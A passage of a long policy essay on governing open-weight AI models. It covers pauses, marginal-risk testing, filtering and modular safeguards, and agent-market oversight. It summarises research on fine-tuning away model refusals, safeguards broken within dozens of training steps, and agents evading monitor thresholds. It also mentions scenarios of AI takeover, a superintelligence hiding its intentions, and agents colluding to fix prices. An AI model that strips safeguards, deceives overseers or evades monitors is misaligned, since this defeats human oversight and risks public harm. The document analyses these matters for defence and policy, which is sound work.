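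The trap exists only if mistakes cost between $1 million and $3 million. Below that range, both suppliers are better off delegating, and above it, neither would delegate, whatever the other did. A liability rule that raised the cost to the owner by more than $1 million would therefore end the trap. A supplier may also delegate too much if other people bear most of the cost of its agent's mistakes.

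Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes where many such choices could lead in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his stories, humanity dies out because of AI, but no single person or machine is the cause. In one of them, companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, then trade more and more with other automated companies. Together they form a "production web" that no longer needs people and gradually uses up the resources people need to live. Critch calls the underlying process "agent-agnostic" because it doesn't depend on which companies take part, so if one refuses to automate, another takes its place.

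The two suppliers' agents serve their owners faithfully, and the owners still end up worse off. Faithful agents also have no particular reason to protect people who own no shares. Both points count against the common objection that a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could be just as efficient and would have no reason to destroy the world they live in. Critch's mechanism is therefore plausible on a small scale, but for it to cause extinction, governments and owners would also have to fail to intervene for a very long time.

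In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) try to explain why nobody might intervene. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Wages make up about 60% of US economic output, and governments need citizens to pay taxes and staff the army. If AI does most of this work, companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose to those that give it up, and governments funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to voters. Repairing one institution can also weaken another. For instance, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, they become more dependent on a government that needs them less. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this.

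Their argument is about AI in general and would also apply if all models were closed. Having many independent operators mainly removes one possible brake. If three companies supplied every agent, a regulator could order them all to require human approval for large deals. With open-weight models, the regulator would have to reach every operator.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only the feedback that makes things worse. People notice when they are losing influence, and they organise, strike and vote. He thinks these accounts underrate the chance of serious social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive. His objection is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but it is hardly reassuring, because he expects the conflict to be disruptive and doesn't claim that people would win.

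In his talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Millidge argues that competition need not destroy everything except the drive to compete. He points to plankton, which compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean without one type driving out the rest. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. He adds that groups whose members cooperate usually beat individuals who don't, so competition also produces friendship, fairness and anger at cheats.

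According to Millidge, cooperation needs roughly equal power, gains from trade, good communication, and agents that remember how others have behaved. The two suppliers might both keep their checks if they met year after year and each could see what the other did. Thousands of anonymous operators would find this much harder. Millidge doubts that AIs will meet all the conditions, because some may become far more powerful than the rest, merge with one another, or be clever enough to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them.

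Diversity among AIs also doesn't guarantee humans a good outcome. An AI that devotes some of its resources to people may grow more slowly than one that devotes none, even if both cooperate perfectly with other AIs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), treats such built-in disadvantages as the hardest version of the problem. Experiments with groups of agents show how some of them cooperate today, but they can't show which traits long competition would favor.

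### Why a pause would not bind everyone

A pause can work among a small group. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines.

If the leading closed laboratories agreed to stop training more capable models for a year, they could probably keep to it, because there are few of them and outsiders could watch their data centres. But the agreement would not cover developers of open-weight models unless they signed it too, and it would not cover operators at all. Anyone with a copy of an open model could go on fine-tuning it, merging it with other models and improving the software around it. An agreement that needs everyone's participation fails if one party refuses,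 a problem that Bostrom and colleagues treat as the mirror image of the unilateralist's curse.

With a lag of six to eight months, the open-weight developers could catch up before the year was over. Going further would be harder for those who rely on distillation, since they would have no better closed model to learn from. A pause by a few laboratories would therefore gain some time, but it would also shrink their lead.

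The post about AI 2027, a widely read forecast of rapid AI progress, also suggests that slowing down the leading laboratories might make open models more dangerous, because society would wait longer for advanced AI that could help defend it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecast's lead author, replied beneath the post that during very rapid progress a year-old model would hardly matter, because far more capable systems with access to US intelligence data would probably discover a terrorist group using one. He said he was not confident of this. His answer assumes that the leaders keep advancing, which a pause would prevent, and that someone has enough surveillance power to find the group.

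### What central control would require

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the general case for such power in his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Physicists could not have ruled this out before they studied the atom.

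His argument has the same structure as the calculation about hospitals, with billions of people in place of 1,000 operators. Police can't reliably stop individuals in advance, no world authority can make states cooperate, and at least a few people will want to cause mass destruction. If a black ball makes that easy enough, somebody will do it. To prevent this, civilisation would need extremely effective preventive policing, strong global governance, or both, depending on the type of threat.

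Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag", a device worn by everyone, with cameras and microphones that send a constant feed to AI systems. These would alert officials to suspicious behaviour. He offers this as a thought experiment and warns that such a system could support tyranny. Similar policing of open-weight models could require authorities to monitor what people run on their own computers as well as in data centres, because capable models can run on a consumer graphics card.

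Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a narrower approach in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025). The non-proliferation part of their plan would keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as governments restrict access to enriched uranium. Governments would track advanced AI chips and check who buys them, and the chips could confirm their location or stop working if smugglers moved them. Developers would protect their weights from theft and build in safeguards against misuse. This approach monitors hardware rather than people, but it still requires licensing authorities, inspections and cooperation between rival states.

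The plan works best while the dangerous weights are secret. Chip controls can reveal a training run that costs billions of dollars, but not a cheap improvement to an already public model. A commenter on the AI 2027 post cites DeepScaleR, a very small open model. About $4,500 of further training made it competitive with frontier models in high-school mathematics, though it remained poor at nearly everything else. The controls could slow new base models, but they would do much less to slow derivatives of old ones.

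Any authority strong enough to enforce these controls would be dangerous too. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines an extreme form of centralisation, in which Western countries merge their efforts to build AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but it might push China to go faster. Its weights would probably be better protected, but rivals would try harder to steal them.

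The research group was most worried about abuse of power. If a centralised project had no competitors, fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose abuses, such as a model secretly trained to be loyal to a small group. The project could promise to submit to checks and balances, but it could break that promise more easily than a company could ignore its rivals. Forethought concludes that centralising is "probably net bad", but stresses that it is very uncertain.

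Forethought's analysis is a good argument against having one owner, but it compares one project with several, not with thousands of operators who can download the weights. Several closed laboratories could watch one another without publishing anything. People who want to restrict open weights can therefore accept Forethought's conclusion, as long as they can explain who would stop those laboratories from acting together.

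### Premises that remain in dispute

Supporters and opponents of restriction could agree on all the arithmetic above and still disagree about the facts behind it, most importantly whether open-weight models will soon let one operator cause harm that everyone else together can't contain. If they won't, a lapse by one of 1,000 operators is usually a local problem, and the case for surveillance or central power is weak. If they will, testing before release matters much more, because a developer can't repair the mistake later.

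It is also unclear whether the lag makes open-weight models harmless or only delays the danger. Kokotajlo's view holds only if defenders use their months of advantage well. The argument about competition depends on the disputed premise that people will keep giving up control after they can see the harms. No one has yet observed an economy in which AI does most of the work.

Governments may have to act before any of this is settled. In *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*, Jang points out that Millidge's view is a reason not to interfere too early, because cooperation may develop through competition. But a network of agents could acquire dangerous abilities before anyone notices, and by then it might be too late to add rules.

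## The case for testing before release

If nobody knows how dangerous open-weight models will become, one response is to test each model before deciding whether to release its weights. The hospital could keep downloading models to handle its purchasing, but a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not be released.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) grants that the benefits of publication had clearly outweighed the risks until then, but doubts that this would hold for highly capable models. It recommends a more thorough assessment before an irreversible release, including a study of how other people could alter the model to misuse it. That study is important because people may misuse an altered version that the developer never tested.

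### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm if people had only existing tools. A model that accurately describes a dangerous virus may add almost no marginal risk if the same description is on Wikipedia.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a six-step assessment and applies it to two kinds of misuse.

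| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat and who poses it | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automatic search tools and need only one flaw | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist; one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 images |
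| 3. Describe existing defences | Defenders use the same tools, add layers of security and reward people who report flaws | Platforms can take down known images, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of an attacker succeeding with an open model | Fine-tuned models can depict a chosen person, need little skill to use and have harmed real victims |
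| 5. Ask how easily new defences could help | Defenders can use models too, and have better access to their own systems | Difficult, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep their better tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models that are already public |
| **Marginal risk in early 2024** | **Low** | **Considerable** |

The verdict on software flaws is out of date. It depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, and models have become much better at hacking since 2024. But the method is still useful because it shows which assumption to check again.

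Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse. They found six incomplete and insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, though they did not call those studies wrong. They also warned against assuming that a closed release is safe, since users can sometimes get around a closed model's safeguards too.

They acknowledge that their method gives no way to weigh a release's added risk against its benefits, and that it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. They also note that it can identify a defence that needs several companies to cooperate, such as a developer and a social media platform, but can't make them cooperate.

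Small marginal risks also add up. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at a score of 100 on some test, and the best open-weight model scores 60. Eight developers then take turns publishing a model 5 points better than the best available. Each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet the last model reaches 100. Since nobody can withdraw the earlier models, *R*₀ rises with each release and makes the next one look more acceptable. A developer therefore has to consider the total risk as well as the marginal risk.

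### Anthropic's position

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position on 27 July 2026, three days after the open letter it had declined to sign. He was responding to reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He opposed a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military domination or repression. He argues that it doesn't matter whether such a model has open weights, and that the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for an army. His second worry is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will pursue aims their developers did not intend. Open-weight models may increase these risks, but he doesn't think banning American businesses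 from using them would help, because the attackers are unlikely to be law-abiding American businesses.

He proposes three measures instead. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It should also act against industrial-scale distillation, which he believes brings Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. Finally, all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to pass safety tests before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

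Amodei agrees with the open letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He disputes its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years. He wants to answer such questions through testing. Testers can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but they can't measure how quickly a country could make and distribute a vaccine.

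Critics, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, have accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) describes the critics' argument that a large laboratory can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a small open-source team. The law firm considers the exemption for less capable models the right answer to this charge, but says AI laboratories should not set the threshold alone.

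The exemption doesn't remove Anthropic's advantage over developers whose open-weight models are highly capable. Suppose Anthropic and Moonshot each have a model that can plan a serious cyberattack. Anthropic can add filters, watch for suspicious accounts and argue that the model is now safe enough to sell. Moonshot can't make the same argument about published weights, because users can switch the filters off. The same test would therefore hold back more open-weight models than closed ones. This follows from a real difference in risk, but it also benefits Anthropic. If a public body set the thresholds and published the results, critics would have less reason to suspect the company's motives.

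### Degrees of release

A developer whose model fails a test for open release may still be able to share it with some users. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a graded scheme. Most models would remain open to everyone. More dangerous ones with clear scientific value would be available only to vetted users, and some might never be released outside the developer.

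| Grade | Who can use the model | What the developer can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone | Further downloads from its own site |
| Verified access | Researchers who pass identity and security checks, and may then download the weights | New approvals, but not the use of copies already handed over |
| Sandbox | Approved users, who can experiment with the model but can't reach its weights | All outside use |
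| No release | The developer's own staff | All use |

Verified access is modeled on medical research, where UK Biobank, for instance, gives sensitive health data to approved researchers who agree to protect it. But if one researcher leaks the weights, anyone could download them. Meta tried to restrict who could use its first LLaMA model in March 2023, and Kapoor and colleagues cite that release as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce. A sandbox is safer, but it rules out some of the research that people want open weights for.

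A developer can also treat the grades as stages, starting with a sandbox, watching how people use the model, and publishing the weights only if nothing alarming happens. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examines technical ways to add further stages. One is to run part of the model on the user's machine and keep the rest on the developer's server. However, attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, and nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold. Another is to publish the model in encrypted form, but current methods work only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than today's language models.

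Özcan and colleagues leave it to government AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity to set the boundaries between the grades. For now, each developer sets its own. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and kept its weights closed. That May, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of ability. A high general score doesn't prove that a model is good at helping people make weapons, so the two companies may have measured different things, but there is no common standard for comparing the models' risks.

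### Testing a model after someone has altered it

A developer can easily test the model it is about to publish, but predicting what other people will turn it into is harder. OpenAI attempted this before August 2025, when it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers tried to make the larger version of gpt-oss as dangerous as possible.

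They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could improve an existing model but not train one like it from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make copies that no longer refused harmful requests, then fine-tuned some in biology and others in hacking. They compared the results with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

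The altered copies refused almost no requests and kept their general abilities. On a set of questions about creating a biological threat, the version intended for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while a fine-tuned copy beat the human experts' score of roughly 20%. A tester who looked only at the release version would have learned almost nothing about the model's underlying knowledge.

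Even so, the altered model was not exceptional for its time. In OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one test and lost on the others, and it did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing. Training on 264 hacking challenges barely helped. The model scored below o3 on every hacking test and, without hints, failed to break through any of five simulated networks. Other methods of improving it added at most four percentage points.

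OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level even after this fine-tuning. OpenAI then released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues describe the marginal risk as small but warn that their estimate is noisy. They did not fine-tune the rival models in the same way, so they probably underestimated those models and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But they also used fairly small training datasets and simple supporting software, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

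The study is good evidence of what an attacker with OpenAI's skills and a few million dollars could have achieved in 2025. It can't establish an upper limit, because another team might succeed where this one failed. Still, it was far more informative than the usual report of how often the released version refuses harmful requests. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

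### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

A test before release would better predict how a model behaves afterwards if the model's behaviour were harder to alter. Most safeguards teach a finished model not to use dangerous knowledge it already has, and further training can undo them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to stop a model from learning such material in the first place.

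Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used a keyword list to flag documents containing at least two suspicious biological terms. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to decide which flagged documents to keep in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The researchers then tested the models with biology questions that are harmless in themselves but closely related to knowledge useful for weapons.

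The filtered models did poorly on these questions and as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. The researchers next tried to teach them the missing biology. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. (A step is one round of adjustments to the weights.)

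A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, such as a scientific paper. Someone who doesn't know what to look for would have more trouble finding the right paper, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of how much this hinders a large model. O'Brien and colleagues also combined filtering with other safeguards, but no combination withstood every attack.

OpenAI had less success with a milder form of filtering. It removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works best when it covers a whole scientific field, and less well against narrow topics or general habits such as rudeness. Hacking may be particularly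 hard to filter out, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

### Removing a module before release

Filtering makes the knowledge unavailable to everyone, including a vaccine laboratory with a good reason to want it. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for such customers, but that is very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a study by AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a way to get both versions from one training run. Amodei cites the work as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

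They add small modules to each layer of an ordinary language model, one for each sensitive subject. If *h* is the information entering the layer, what comes out is

output = E₁(*h*) + *m*₂E₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙEₙ(*h*).

E₁ is the general core, which is always on. The other terms are the modules, and each *m* is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). During training, a virology text always changes the virology module but only sometimes changes the core, so most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module. Before publishing the weights, the developer could delete the virology module and still offer the complete model to trusted laboratories through its own service.

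Roland and colleagues scored a model's knowledge of a subject by how far through training an ordinary model reaches the same level. A score of 0.6 in virology means the model predicts virology texts as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. The score doesn't fall to zero because much of what a model needs to predict a scientific paper is general English. On a set of children's stories, the modular model scored 0.95 on subjects it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for separately trained, filtered models. Producing five versions with the modular model took a fifth as much training as producing them separately.

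The researchers then trained models with 800 million parameters on real texts about virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, plus code in the programming language Lisp. The modular method again performed about as well as filtering. It had a clear advantage when only half the texts had subject labels, which is closer to what a real developer faces. Models trained with it scored 0.60 on the subjects they were supposed to lose, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Removing a subject worked even better in larger models, up to 5 billion parameters.

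This is encouraging, but DeepSeek-R1 is more than 100 times larger than the largest model in the study. The researchers also measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help someone in a laboratory. They don't yet know whether later stages of training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. They tried to restore the missing knowledge with only about half a million tokens, while the largest attempt in Deep Ignorance used 600 times as many.

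| Safeguard | Model tested | How well it held | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful requests | gpt-oss, about 120 billion parameters | Refusals fell to almost zero | Its developer |
| Other safeguards added after training | Various | Often gone within dozens of steps; the best lasted several hundred | Outside teams, as reviewed by Casper and colleagues |
| Filtered training data | 6.9 billion parameters | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps | O'Brien and colleagues, who designed it |
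| Removable modules | Up to 5 billion parameters | About as well as filtering, against a much weaker attempt | Roland and colleagues, who designed them |

According to Casper and colleagues, designers often report that their safeguards survive training on thousands of examples or more, but outside testers tend to break them much sooner. Even a safeguard that survives 10,000 steps of training may not offer much protection. They estimate that an attempt lasting thousands of steps could take minutes and cost tens of dollars, though collecting suitable training data might be harder. Their list of 16 unsolved problems includes how to make safeguards last longer, and they are not sure that any safeguard can make misuse meaningfully difficult.

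For now, developers should assume that others can remove a model's refusals, and test what the model knows with them removed. Filtering and modules may eventually let developers release models that would otherwise be too dangerous, but no one has shown that they work in a model as capable as Kimi K3.

### Thousands of derivatives

Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025. Casper and colleagues report that people have created thousands of open-weight text models by fine-tuning away the safeguards of existing ones. If testing a model the way OpenAI tested gpt-oss cost $1 million, testing 200,000 models would cost $200 billion.

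Testing base models is more realistic than testing every derivative. If a base model stays below the danger level after a serious attempt to make it dangerous, most of its derivatives probably will too, because few of their makers have OpenAI's skills or budget. Qwen is so popular that testing a few Qwen models gives some evidence about a large share of all derivatives. But it gives less evidence about a derivative that someone has merged with another model or trained on the outputs of a more capable one.

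Testing the base model also doesn't establish whether a particular derivative is safe for the hospital to use, because whoever made the derivative could have added a backdoor or accidentally weakened a safeguard. The hospital would need a separate check of the copy it downloads. Casper and colleagues call for cheaper tests that hubs could run on large numbers of models, and for better ways to identify a model's parents from its weights. These could help a hub find the descendants of a dangerous model, though it could remove only those on its own site.

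### A country that declines to test

Amodei accepts that testing would be effective only if it were global and included China. He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. But the United States, where Anthropic is based, has decided to exempt open-weight models from testing.

A single country that refuses to take part can undermine the tests everywhere else. Suppose Britain holds back a model because it would greatly increase the risk of cyberattacks. If a developer in another country then publishes an equally capable model, *R*₀ rises and the marginal risk of the British model falls almost to zero. The British model now passes, even though it has not changed. Under a pure marginal-risk rule, the least cautious country would in effect set the standard for the rest.

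Partial testing would still have some value. Only a few countries have developers that can train a leading model, so an agreement would not need every government's signature. Evaluators can also download a foreign model as soon as it appears, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. This can't prevent the release, but it lets them warn defenders what to prepare for.

### Tools that arrive later

A model that passes its tests can become more dangerous without any change to its weights. New software may let it work on a problem for longer, search the internet better or divide a task among several copies. For example, the filtered models in Deep Ignorance lacked biological knowledge, but a good search tool could supply some of it. Fine-tuning methods also improve, so an alteration that was too expensive in 2025 might be cheap two years later.

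Developers can allow for better fine-tuning tools in the future by leaving a margin. If a model becomes dangerous at a test score of 100, a developer might refuse to publish any model that reaches 80 after the developer's best attempt at fine-tuning it. The size of the margin would be partly a guess, since nobody can test with tools that don't yet exist. A larger margin gives more protection but keeps more harmless models closed.

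New tools can make an old model more capable, but by then newer models will probably be better still, so an attacker may have little reason to use the old one. Defences may also have improved. The danger is greatest when a new tool suddenly makes many existing models more capable, because copies are already widely distributed and defenders have had no time to respond. A pass is therefore provisional, and evaluators should retest widely used models when better tools appear.

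### Waiting for the first serious harm

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests making an honest prediction about open-weight models but not campaigning to restrict them until they cause serious harm. His reasons are mostly political. He thinks the public resents even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster but demands strong action after a first, smaller one, and he gives the September 11 attacks and Covid as examples. He concludes that people who worry about AI should save their influence for dangers where the first warning would come too late.

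By this test, he would not wait for a superintelligent AI to attempt a takeover, because it would hide its intentions until it could win. But he would wait in the case of hacking. If criminals used open-weight models to do billions of dollars of damage, governments would restrict the models long before the internet collapsed. And if defenders turned out to have the advantage, waiting would have avoided giving up the benefits of open weights needlessly.

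He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism, with less confidence. Most past attacks killed nobody, and AI would presumably make attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly. An attack that killed two people instead of one would be terrible, but it would alert governments while there was still time to act.

Alexander recognises the main weakness in this argument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no small attack before a catastrophic one becomes possible. Suppose attempts happen at random, on average λ times a year, and AI takes *T* years to go from making attacks noticeably worse to making them catastrophic. The chance of no warning is then e^(−λ*T*). With one attempt every two years and a gap of one year, that chance is about 61%. With four attempts a year and the same gap, it is about 2%. These figures are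 only illustrative, but they show how much the chance depends on the rate of attempts and the speed of progress. Alexander expects AI to encourage more attempts, which would make a warning more likely, and thinks that hacking alone would be enough to get people's attention.

Alexander's plan to wait for a small attack before imposing a ban also fails if the models already published by then could cause a catastrophe, because the ban would stop only new releases.

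Governments also might not react as he expects. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. This serious harm is happening now, yet governments have not banned open-weight models in response. Mass deaths or a huge financial loss might provoke a stronger response, but Özcan and colleagues think waiting for clear evidence of harm would be a serious mistake.

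Alexander's argument is more persuasive against a ban than against testing. He doesn't object to policies that restrict some open-weight models if those policies are good for other reasons. Testing would also make his plan safer. Closed models are usually several months ahead of open-weight ones, so testing them could show that a dangerous ability was coming before it reached open-weight models, without anyone having to be attacked first.

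## The case for governing how the models interact

Tests before release examine one model at a time, so they miss some harm that comes from how agents deal with one another. The two glove suppliers, for example, both end up worse off by letting their agents close deals unchecked, though neither agent is faulty. A better model would not solve this problem, but a different market rule could. For instance, the hospitals could agree to buy only from suppliers that have a person check every deal.

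Supporters want to govern the network as well as each model. This approach suits open-weight models because it only requires other parties to refuse to deal with an agent that breaks the rules, so nobody has to recall a copy.

### From AI services to agent markets

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected very advanced AI to take the form of "comprehensive AI services", many systems that each perform a limited task, including developing new services. He questioned the common assumption that it would be a single agent with aims of its own. A translation system, for example, might need to know a great deal about chemistry and history, but its job ends when it has translated the text. Complex services would combine simpler ones, and some would specialise in coordinating the rest. People could then use superintelligent abilities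 without building a superintelligent agent.

Drexler expected competition to push people to hand tactical decisions to AI, where speed matters, but not strategic ones, where the stakes are higher and people have time to weigh the AI's advice. The glove suppliers fit the prediction about tactical decisions. But thousands of small decisions can determine a company's direction even if its managers keep control of the strategy. Drexler also listed risks, such as services that help bad actors, and called for more study of how to stop groups of services from behaving like an agent.

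His model could describe a world in which one company ran every service. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider agents with different owners that trade with one another. They classify such economies by whether someone designed them and by how "permeable" they are, meaning how easily events among the agents and events in the human economy affect each other. They believe a vast, highly permeable agent economy is emerging without anyone planning it.

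Their main cautionary example is the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices that researchers attribute to automated trading programs reacting to one another. A similar crash among purchasing agents could leave hospitals without supplies. No single operator can prevent this by making the economy less permeable, because permeability depends on what everyone else does.

They also worry about fairness, since early studies suggest that people with more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals. One remedy they consider is to give every user the same amount of a special currency, which the users' agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing time. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who wanted an auction after which nobody would prefer someone else's share to their own. But a more capable agent might bid more cleverly with the same budget.

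### Patchwork AGI

In December 2025, several of the same Google DeepMind researchers applied this picture to safety. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills. No single agent would have general intelligence, but by passing tasks to one another, the agents could together do whatever people can.

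Several agents could produce a financial report together, for example. One agent divides up the work. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to find trends. The first agent then combines the results. This arrangement makes economic sense because a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, and protocols such as MCP and A2A make it easier for agents to find one another. The network's abilities could grow gradually, or jump when someone introduces a better way of dividing tasks. People might also do some of the work, but the network would still count as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs.

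Tomašev and colleagues suggest several signs by which to recognise a patchwork AGI:

- Groups of agents routinely solve problems that none of their members could solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields.
- The hardest tasks that the best groups can complete become rapidly harder, and new partnerships often produce new abilities.
- Some agents settle into a stable cluster that exchanges large amounts of information, which the researchers call an "intelligence core".

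These signs would be hard to interpret. The hospital's and the supplier's agents already complete a purchase that neither could complete alone, and a busy cluster might just be a popular service. The researchers give no numerical threshold that separates a patchwork AGI from an ordinary network. They accept that a patchwork AGI may emerge gradually, in which case monitors should watch trends instead. Monitors would also need records of who communicates with whom. Two agents that use A2A can exchange messages directly, so there may be no central body with those records.

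Progress in individual models has weakened part of the argument. The researchers noted that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. By May 2026, the research organisation METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of 16 hours or more. If one model can write the whole financial report, a network is less likely to reach general intelligence first, though it may still be cheaper. But the case for governing interactions doesn't depend on patchwork AGI, because far less capable agents could also cause a crash or conspire to fix prices.

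### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, because one layer may catch what another misses. Suppose each layer misses one harmful action in ten. If the layers fail independently, one harmful action in 10,000 gets past all four, but if every layer misses the same actions, one in ten does.

Market design sets the rules under which agents trade. Agents would reach outside data only through approved gateways, and a person would approve actions with serious effects in the real world. These limits create a conflict between safety and usefulness, since an agent that can't affect the real world can't buy physical goods. People also can't check thousands of deals a minute.

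The market would also need to stop careless agents from undercutting careful ones, because safety checks take time and money. The researchers hope buyers will pay more for certified agents, and would also charge agents for the harm they cause others. For example, an agent would pay a high fee to add text that is 95% repetition to a shared database, because that text makes the database slower and less accurate for everyone. A tiny tax on every message could also discourage agents from flooding one another with offers.

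Baseline agent safety covers each agent before it enters the market. The agent should resist manipulation, leave a record that people can audit, and stop when an authorised person orders it to. Stopping it may not be enough if it has already passed parts of its task to others, so the system must also track those parts. Outside controls can add protection. The existing system CaMeL uses a separate program to restrict where data can go, so even a tricked agent can't send information to a forbidden place.

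Open weights make this layer harder to enforce. If the supplier fine-tunes its model the day after certification, the certificate describes a model that the supplier no longer runs. The hospital can't detect the change from the messages it receives. Special hardware could prove which version is running, but it would add to the cost and wouldn't prove that the version is safe.

Monitoring and oversight would catch problems the rules don't cover. Trained overseers would watch for sudden changes, attack groups of agents to test them, and reconstruct what happened after an accident. Since advanced agents might learn to stay just below any known alarm threshold, the researchers would keep the thresholds secret and change them over time.

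Regulation brings in authority from outside the market. Governments could require agents to meet common standards and stop any group of agents from gaining too much power. Insurers could charge more to cover riskier agents or refuse to cover them. When many agents contribute to one harm, one proposal is to treat them somewhat like a company, which the law can hold responsible as a whole.

This is a research programme rather than a working system, and Tomašev and colleagues say many of the measures still need to be developed.

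### The working parts

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe the tools such a system would need. They compare making an agent safer to training a driver, and the infrastructure around it to traffic lights and roundabouts. The infrastructure is meant to connect actions to the people responsible, shape how agents deal with one another, and respond when something goes wrong.

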